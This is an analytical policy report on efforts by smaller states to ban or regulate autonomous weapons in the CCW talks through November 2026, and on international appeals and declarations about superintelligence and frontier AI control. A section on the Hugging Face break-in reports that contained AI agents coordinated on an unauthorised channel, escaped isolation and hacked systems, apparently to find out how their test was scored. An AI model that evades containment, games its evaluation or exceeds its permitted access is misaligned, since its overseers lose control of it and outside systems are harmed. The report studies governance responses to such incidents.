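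The talks made some progress. In 2023 the members gave the experts three years to draft "elements of an instrument", and the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a common text. In September 2025 Brazil announced that 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico, but also France, Germany, Norway and Pakistan. The number of countries passed 70 after a group of African states joined in March 2026.

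American and Russian representatives deleted or weakened many provisions of the experts' final report, a process that someone familiar with the session described to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". The experts then adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

### The proposed rule

Most governments that want a treaty favour banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest, but they disagree about how much to ban. The experts' version would prohibit weapons that nobody can use without violating international humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians. A sceptic can reply that this ban would add little because such weapons are already illegal.

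The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a stronger rule that would ban weapons people cannot meaningfully control and any autonomous weapon that targets people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under conditions, such as limits on where and for how long they may operate. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains that control is needed because whoever activates an autonomous weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

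Some governments found the phrase "meaningful human control" too strict, so In den Bosch proposed "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which would allow the amount of supervision to vary. A ship's defences against incoming missiles in the open sea might need less supervision than a drone over a town.

Most states liked the compromise but disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law already requires human judgment and control. The United States called judgment and control useful guidance, not a legal requirement. India and Israel asked whether the duty would apply during a weapon's design as well as its use. The American position is awkward for Washington because it implies that only new law could require human control.

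The experts' text does not address weapons that target people. This matters for a stigma campaign because a ban on such weapons would be the part of the rule most like the landmine ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says negotiators must add such a ban.

### Costa Rica's regional conference

In February 2023 Costa Rica invited Latin American and Caribbean governments, experts, international bodies and campaigners to a two-day conference in Belén, near San José. The organisers held it outside the official forum and focused mainly on the weapons' effects on people, as in the nuclear campaign. In the Belén communiqué, the governments promised to promote "the urgent negotiation of a legally binding international instrument" with both prohibitions and regulations (The Tico Times, 2023).

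Russia and the United States cannot block the conclusions of a regional conference, although those conclusions do not legally bind them. Such a conference also lets small states arrive in Geneva with a joint position, much as the same region had endorsed Austria's nuclear pledge as a bloc in 2015. Caribbean governments issued their own declaration later in 2023, and West African states met in Sierra Leone in 2024. Costa Rica also helped write a complete draft protocol, which it and 13 other CCW members submitted in May 2023.

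By November 2026 Costa Rica still supported the effort but was no longer one of its leaders. It had been a main co-sponsor of the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. Its ambassador Maritza Chan Valverde had chaired the Assembly's disarmament committee and spoken at UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025, and by August 2026 she headed disarmament at the foreign ministry in San José. But Costa Rica was not among the seven states that proposed a mandate for the Review Conference. Panama was the only Central American state in that group. Nothing indicates that Costa Rica had changed its mind about a treaty.

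### Austria's resolutions and the Vienna conference

In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna with participants from more than 100 countries. Like the humanitarian conferences, it had open attendance, and the host wrote a summary that no government could veto. The foreign minister at the time, Alexander Schallenberg, called it "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who directed the building of the first atomic bomb. Campaigners were still using the comparison in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026).

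Austria also took the issue to the General Assembly, where the nuclear ban's supporters had won their mandate by majority vote. It has sponsored a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The disarmament committee votes in the autumn and the full Assembly confirms the result, usually in December. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions, using figures from the United Nations, Løvold, Bruun and colleagues, and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The opponents listed are from the full Assembly vote, except in 2026, when they are from the committee vote.

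| Year | Committee | Full Assembly | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 but against it in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. Israel went from abstaining to voting against. Bruun and colleagues think the new American administration, greater international tension and objections to the wording all probably contributed to these changes. In 2025 the United States also turned against a related resolution on military AI, which its delegation said risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control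 Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

India opposed the first resolution but none of the later ones. Argentina had helped write the draft protocol of May 2023 but abstained in 2025, as did China and Poland.

In these votes, the United States sided with Russia, Belarus and North Korea, which is embarrassing for a government that usually condemns all three. But for decades, American governments had put up with even more lopsided votes against the embargo on Cuba.

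The resolutions also asked for much less than the one that launched the nuclear negotiations in 2016. In 2023 the Assembly put the subject on its agenda, and in 2024 it arranged two days of informal talks in New York. Ninety-six states attended the talks in May 2025, and many welcomed discussion of matters that the CCW hardly covers, such as the weapons' use by police forces or armed groups. But the 2025 resolution scheduled no further talks, and in 2026 the committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Many of the 163 states that voted for this may have done so because it left the decision to the CCW in Geneva, where opponents could still block it.

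### Mexico's coalitions

Mexico worked mostly through groups of states. In 2022 it and Chile gave the CCW's experts a paper setting out what a binding treaty should contain. It was a main co-sponsor of the Assembly's 2025 resolution. In September 2026 it sponsored a forum in New York with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. Eduardo Sanchez, a senior official at Mexico's foreign ministry, told the forum that people "cannot delegate matters of life and death to an algorithm", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

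In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Negotiators would have met for 25 days in 2027 and delivered a draft by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal contained no prohibitions of its own, only a commitment to start from the elements the experts had agreed on.

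This approach was gentler than the one Mexico had taken at the Nayarit conference on nuclear weapons in 2014, and it won a broader coalition. Even Belgium, which hosts American nuclear bombs and rejects the nuclear ban, put its name to this proposal. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, supported an Irish-led statement calling for a strict negotiating mandate. These partners made the campaign harder to dismiss, but they also had more reason than Mexico to keep the United States satisfied.

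### The Review Conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. When the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, states could at most decide to begin negotiating one. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee handling the issue, had offered a compromise that gave negotiators until 2028.

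The fullest account of what followed is by Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter published by Lex International. He wants a treaty, but news agencies reported the same main events.

On Monday Russia blocked the agenda and objected to the rights of observers, including the European Union. The delegates continued informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks about voluntary guidelines. A clear majority backed Schialer's compromise early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. Pakistan's delegates said the convention's credibility depended on the decision.

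By Thursday evening every operative part of the compromise was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon the delegates considered a "framework protocol", although hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

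*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the treaty's supporters then gave up one point after another. They replaced the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases were gone by 3:30, and before 5 a.m. the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts are to report back in 2028.

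Russia was the most visible obstacle, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany asked for an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat said that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. The need for consensus constrained these supporters too, because refusing the final wording would have ended the talks without a treaty.

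The word "negotiate" is easy to overrate, because the offer Russia rejected at 2 a.m. included no commitment to a binding treaty either and would have kept the veto. Comparing the final text with earlier mandates (United Nations, 2022; United Nations, 2025) is a better way to judge how far the talks had moved.

| Decision | What the experts were to do by consensus |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | "elaborate" possible measures |
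| November 2023 | "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument |
| November 2026 | "elaborate" an instrument |

The members had used the same verb five years earlier, but its object had since changed from measures to parts of an instrument, and then to an instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but accepted that it might be seen as falling short. Fihn said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Fihn's judgement seems more accurate, because the states that oppose binding rules can still block them in 2028.

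### What carried over badly from the nuclear campaign

The nuclear and landmine campaigns had depended on survivors. When Stop Killer Robots began, it had hardly any victims to bring to meetings because the weapons it feared were mostly still in development, so its members had to describe future harm. By August 2026 there were reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But unlike the survivors of Hiroshima, who did not have to prove what kind of bomb had been used, a survivor of a drone strike may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target.

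The campaign has had more success with public opinion. A survey published in October 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 per cent of British respondents favoured one. The figure is weak evidence of how firm that support is, both because of its source and because support for the nuclear ban proved fragile in the United States.

Negotiators still have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, though they never had to argue over what a nuclear weapon was. China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep the word "lethal" in the description. Most other states want to delete it, because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and because the word might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property.

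India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets by themselves. They worry that a looser one would cover existing guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues see this as a dispute about interests, with each government trying to influence which weapons a future agreement would not restrict.

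Even with an agreed definition, violations would be hard to detect. An inspector can recognise a landmine by looking at it, but a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack one day might, after a software change, attack without it the next. A rule about human control is therefore more like the technical landmine protocol of 1996 than the ban of 1997. Outsiders would need records of how an army used the weapon before they could accuse it of breaking the rule, which is another reason campaigners want a plain ban on systems that target people.

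The war in Ukraine made autonomous weapons more attractive just as the talks reached their deadline. A drone that can finish an attack alone remains useful when jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Activists told the Associated Press that such drones had carried out strikes in a few cases but were not yet widely used. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. European governments that had just left the landmine treaty to prepare for a Russian attack were unlikely to accept strict limits on drones. It is also awkward to shame a country for using autonomous drones to resist an invasion.

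Finally, the nuclear ban drew much of its support from states that resented their inferior rank under the NPT. No treaty divides states into those that may have autonomous weapons and those that may not, and many countries can make or buy them. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, told the New York forum that the technology was becoming more accessible and would affect far more than a few advanced states. According to Stop Killer Robots, some of the governments that want negotiations have declared a military interest in the weapons.

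The supporters therefore cannot present the dispute as one between a privileged few and the rest of the world. But they do not face the obstacle Considine identified in the nuclear case, because no older treaty makes it legitimate for certain states to own autonomous weapons.

### Stay in the CCW or leave

The treaty's supporters can keep working under the new mandate until 2028 or take the issue to a forum where states can vote. They could ask the General Assembly to convene negotiations, as it did for the nuclear ban, or hold a conference of willing states outside the UN, as Canada did for landmines.

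Those who prefer to stay in the CCW can argue that it includes most of the countries whose behaviour a treaty would have to change. The states that negotiated the nuclear ban were willing to proceed without the nuclear-armed states, but most governments in these talks want limits that armies will follow in battle. The United States and Russia will not follow rules they had no part in writing, and France and Germany might not join a treaty that their main allies rejected. Leaving would also endanger the text that the experts agreed in September, which is weak but has everyone's consent.

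Løvold wants supporters of a treaty to leave the Geneva talks. He argues that the new mandate gives Russia and the United States a veto over any move towards binding rules, so two more years of work may end in another night of deletions. Delay also favours the states building the weapons, because an army that has trained and planned around a system will be harder to persuade to give it up. A treaty adopted by vote could include the ban on systems that target people, which is unlikely to survive in Geneva. If the landmine treaty's record is a guide, it might also influence some states that stayed outside, though probably not Russia.

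States could also use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any member propose a protocol in writing. If a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 members, and by August 2026, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. That narrow margin is uncertain because a government that supports negotiations in principle may not want to start them over American objections, as the retreat in November suggests.

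Another weakness of Article 8 is that it requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could not stop the conference from meeting, but they could attend and claim a veto over its result. A treaty that no single state can block would probably have to come from the General Assembly or a separate conference, and supporters would need governments willing to act without the military powers. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand did so for the nuclear ban. Belgium and Germany did so for landmines and cluster munitions, but refused to do so for nuclear weapons, which their alliance relied on.

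## What smaller states have said and done about superintelligence, 2023–2026

At first, governments discussed AI only in general terms. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway horse", while American diplomats worried about censorship and repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Two years later, a prominent appeal to ban superintelligence came from outside government.

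### Two public appeals in 2025

On 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual session, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "do-not-cross" limits for AI and cited earlier international agreements as precedents. The more than 200 signatories included ten Nobel Prize winners, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*.

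The organisers suggested some limits as examples but left the choice to governments. Gizmodo complained that they were specific only about the form of an agreement, which they said should have a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. People with different fears about AI could all sign such an appeal, but unlike the landmine campaign, it did not single out one activity as unacceptable. By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines.

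The second appeal, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, did name a target. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories ranging from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. More than 800 prominent people signed, according to one signatory, who later wrote a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI urging the British government to act.

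The two conditions make this demand milder than the nuclear ban, which sets no conditions under which the weapons would become acceptable. The institute also criticized technology companies, which it said were pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without oversight or broad public consent. A campaign modeled on the nuclear ban would also have to criticize the governments that allow or encourage this work.

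### The UN's panel and dialogue

In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, the Global Dialogue. At a series of meetings in New York in September 2025, officials and industry figures called for more international scrutiny of AI (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026.

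The panel gave its first warning in June, shortly before that session. According to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, the panel said that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", and that it was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt.

These bodies do for smaller states some of what the humanitarian conferences did for the nuclear campaign. They let experts describe a danger that crosses borders, but neither has a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In March 2026 a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former leaders, called for a "more inclusive global dialogue" and objected to treating AI as a race between a few countries or companies.

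### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. The independent evaluator METR (2026) investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, were exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

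Governments worried about losing control of AI could now cite an incident with a known company, a known victim and an independent investigation, whereas before they had mostly had to cite predictions. In September, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that such incidents, together with warnings from company insiders, had made AI a major topic at that month's General Assembly.

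The break-in was still a weaker basis for stigma than the bombing of Hiroshima or injuries from landmines. There were no reports that it had injured anyone, and the victim was an AI company. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, spoke to the Security Council in September alongside the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The three asked for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, whereas survivors of nuclear explosions had asked governments to ban nuclear weapons.

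The agents were also not superintelligent. Their behaviour showed that a leading company could not reliably contain the systems it already had. That supports a prohibition on building far stronger ones, but it supports stricter testing at least as strongly, and most governments later requested stricter testing.

According to a late-September headline on The News International's website, Australia accused an OpenAI agent of hacking a government system and learned of the hack only months after it happened.

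### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was foreign minister when his country planned the first humanitarian conference on nuclear weapons. In mid-September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly warned about the speed of AI development, Støre compared the AI industry to the arms industry. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of weapons companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

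On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released a joint appeal for control of frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and the first signatures.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote that "22 countries" led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that day. This is almost certainly the same document, because the date, the leading countries and the message all match, but Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the total a day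 later as 21 countries and the Commission.

The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
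- UN members should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

The third request is the most ambitious, but the leaders asked UN members only to explore an institution, not to create one. They did not say which capabilities should trigger a meeting, or call for development to stop while states talked. Two of the three elements in the red lines campaign's model, verification and an international body, appear here in a softer form, but the first, a list of prohibitions, is missing.

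The Call does not condemn anyone. The leaders wrote that "we have seen capable AI systems" get around safeguards and enter real-world systems without permission, which fits the Hugging Face break-in, but they did not mention OpenAI or the United States, or use the word "superintelligence." In Link and Phelan's account, stigma begins when people attach a label to someone, and the Call contains no label and names no one to attach it to. Støre's remark about weapons makers, five days earlier, was much closer to an accusation.

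Leaving out an accusation let governments sign even if they had close ties to Washington or wanted AI companies to invest in their countries. But it also gave no government or company a reason to defend itself.

### A different coalition

Although Støre had helped start the humanitarian initiative, most of the governments that joined him on AI had stayed outside the nuclear ban treaty. The table sorts the 20 countries on the first list by their position on nuclear weapons.

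| Position | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Party to the ban treaty | Ireland, Kazakhstan, South Africa | 3 |
| Umbrella state | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Turkey | 12 |
| Neither | Bahrain, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | 5 |

Only three of the ban treaty's 75 parties signed the Call, while American allies made up more than half of the signatories. The Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the ban treaty in 2017, signed, and so did Singapore, the only state to abstain. Austria, Mexico, Brazil, Costa Rica and New Zealand, which had all worked for the ban treaty, did not sign. No country in Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands signed, and these are the regions where support for the ban treaty is strongest.

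The absent states did not necessarily disagree with the Call. It stayed open for more signatures, and the first list may mainly reflect whom Støre and Stubb telephoned. The next day at the General Assembly, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, used harsher language than anything in the Call. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him as accusing a handful of technology companies of "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel.

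A complaint from coalition members such as Canada, Germany and Australia might carry more weight with the United States than one from the states that wrote the nuclear ban. It is used to criticism from those states, and it found isolating Cuba harder when its own allies refused to help. But most of the coalition's governments chose American protection over a treaty that stigmatized nuclear weapons, so they may also be reluctant to stigmatize American AI projects.

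### The American answer

On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He called the technology "super intelligence" and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", but promised to watch it closely. The next day, in the Security Council, the United States called itself the leader in the field and again rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

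This resembles the nuclear powers' pride in deterrence. The administration has also adopted the word that campaigners use for the danger. The law firm Arnold & Porter reported in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". If the usage spreads, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence will have to explain that they do not want to ban ordinary AI, such as translation software.

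While Washington rejected international controls, the heads of leading AI companies were asking the UN for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The head of a missile manufacturer would be unlikely to say this about missiles. Such statements help critics by making the danger harder to dismiss as a foreign invention, but they also let the companies present themselves as responsible while they continue building AI.

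The administration's alternative was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and company leaders signed on 29 September, eight days after the Call. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

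Outside auditors would meet part of the Call's first request, so Washington objected more to foreign governments having authority over scrutiny than to scrutiny itself. Nothing indicates that the Call led to the accord. The summer's incidents and the companies' own warnings also put pressure on the White House.

### The Chinese answer

China did not sign the Call either, but it spoke in favour of international governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against major powers that use their lead to pursue "digital hegemony". China also asked for more cooperation on open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and said technology companies should accept public regulation.

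As with the nuclear ban, China took a friendlier tone than the United States but accepted no new obligations. Many smaller states share its complaint about hegemony, which applies more to American companies than to Chinese ones. More open-source cooperation would spread the technology more evenly but would not slow its development.

The Chinese debate on safety has since become more serious. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theoretical journal Qiushi published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language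 on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay could be useful to smaller states, since shaming a government depends on a standard that the government shares. But the five recognised nuclear powers also expressed "deep concern" about nuclear war in 2010 and kept their arsenals. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence can likewise decide to build it first, with better safeguards.

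### The Paris Call

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron, whose country had not signed the first declaration, hosted a meeting that produced a second. In September he had told the General Assembly that France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier models, and had called for the capacity to audit them independently.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. None of the six is a party to the nuclear ban treaty. All but France had signed the September appeal, which the declaration cites as groundwork. Ten companies also signed the declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign. China, Google and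 Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish results that are not sensitive. They named loss of control among the risks and accepted independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. The companies also promised ways to shut their systems down. But the declaration set no shared limit on risk, and the French safety organisation CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Governments also published different versions of the text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits it from the same sentence.

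In Paris, the coalition moved further from the nuclear model. The nuclear powers had no part in writing the ban treaty, but AI companies helped set the terms on which they would be judged. Their involvement may lead to better testing sooner, because evaluators need their cooperation. It also makes OpenAI one of the governments' safety partners four months after the break-in.

### Who has called for a prohibition

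No national government appears to have called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The governments that signed the September and November texts asked for testing, transparency, common standards and some form of international oversight. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, told the Security Council that it could not wait for a collapse before organising a common defence, but he also warned against regulating too much. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more worried that the benefits of AI would be shared unequally. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. In November, Britain and Norway promised in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to work together on international governance.

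Senior UN officials have gone somewhat further. Semafor reports that António Guterres wants a ban on autonomous weapons, which he called "morally repugnant". He was milder on AI in general, asking the General Assembly in September for "responsible pacing" and a risk management framework backed by independent oversight. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, until research has made it safe. That would restrict one likely route to superintelligence without banning superintelligence itself.

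Campaigners welcomed the governments' statements but wanted more. Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, said heads of state had recognised for the first time that companies could not manage the risks alone. Aguirre wanted every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement and bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. Two days after the Call, the campaigner Andrea Miotti was still asking for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

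The most prominent politician to propose a ban is an American, Senator Bernie Sanders. On 3 September he announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). The pause would last until a new federal agency had rules in place. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* defines the banned systems broadly, to include any that match or exceed human abilities across many kinds of tasks and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The penalties would be comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. Sanders is an independent and does not speak for the US government, but foreign governments could cite his bill as an American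 precedent if they decide to ask for a ban themselves.

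## Whether a ban treaty could stigmatize superintelligence projects

No government has proposed a treaty against superintelligence, but two detailed drafts exist. In one, middle powers would use trade to make the United States and China stop developing it. The other comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's draft would start with an agreement between the two superpowers.

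Both drafts depend on inspections and penalties. A short prohibition like the TPNW would be much easier for weaker states to write, but it would have to work mainly through stigma. The nuclear campaign could define what it wanted to ban, point to demonstrated harm, and name the states that had the weapons. It also had about a decade to work and at least some audiences those states respected. A campaign against superintelligence would have only some of these advantages.

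### An object nobody has built

Superintelligence is harder to define than a nuclear weapon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, defines it as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft regulates the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which can be counted. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.

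These limits are well below current practice. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the maximum. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had exceeded ten times the maximum by 2025.

A limit on computation, such as 10^24 operations, can be enforced, but it is a poor basis for stigma because it does not horrify people as a photograph of a burned child does. The limit would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of its previous level each year, so after three years a limit of 10^24 would have to be roughly 4 × 10^22 to have the same effect. For this reason, they also want to restrict research.

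*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more optimistic. It argues that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into a country's economy, the conditions under which inspections have worked in the past. This might be true of a secret government programme, but it fits the leading companies badly because they sell general-purpose models to the public and build the next generation on the same research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong.

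One advantage of banning superintelligence now is that nobody has built it yet. There would be no arsenal to dismantle, no military doctrine built around it and no treaty recognising some states as rightful owners, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for five nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues cite the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a weapon early. But that protocol bans only the use and transfer of the lasers, not their production. Armies that gave them up also had plenty of other weapons, whereas a government that gave up superintelligence would be giving up what some of its advisers consider the largest prize in history.

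### Harm, builders and audiences

The harm from superintelligence is also harder to demonstrate. Survivors of Hiroshima could describe what had happened to them, but the worst harm from superintelligence, human extinction, is a forecast and would leave no survivors to testify. The break-in at Hugging Face showed a loss of control on a small scale, but nobody was reported hurt.

Campaigners can quote AI developers and researchers on the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Missile manufacturers have made no comparable statements for their critics to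 use. Still, estimated risks move people less than actual injuries do, and many of those who warn about AI also promise that it will cure diseases.

A campaign against superintelligence faces a difficulty the nuclear campaign never had, because many people want what better AI could bring them, whereas few people outside governments felt they would lose anything if the warheads disappeared. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would let everyone keep using existing models and would encourage specialised AI for medicine and science, but they admit it would forgo useful abilities and hurt industry and financial markets. Poor countries, which supplied most of the votes for the nuclear ban, might feel the loss most.

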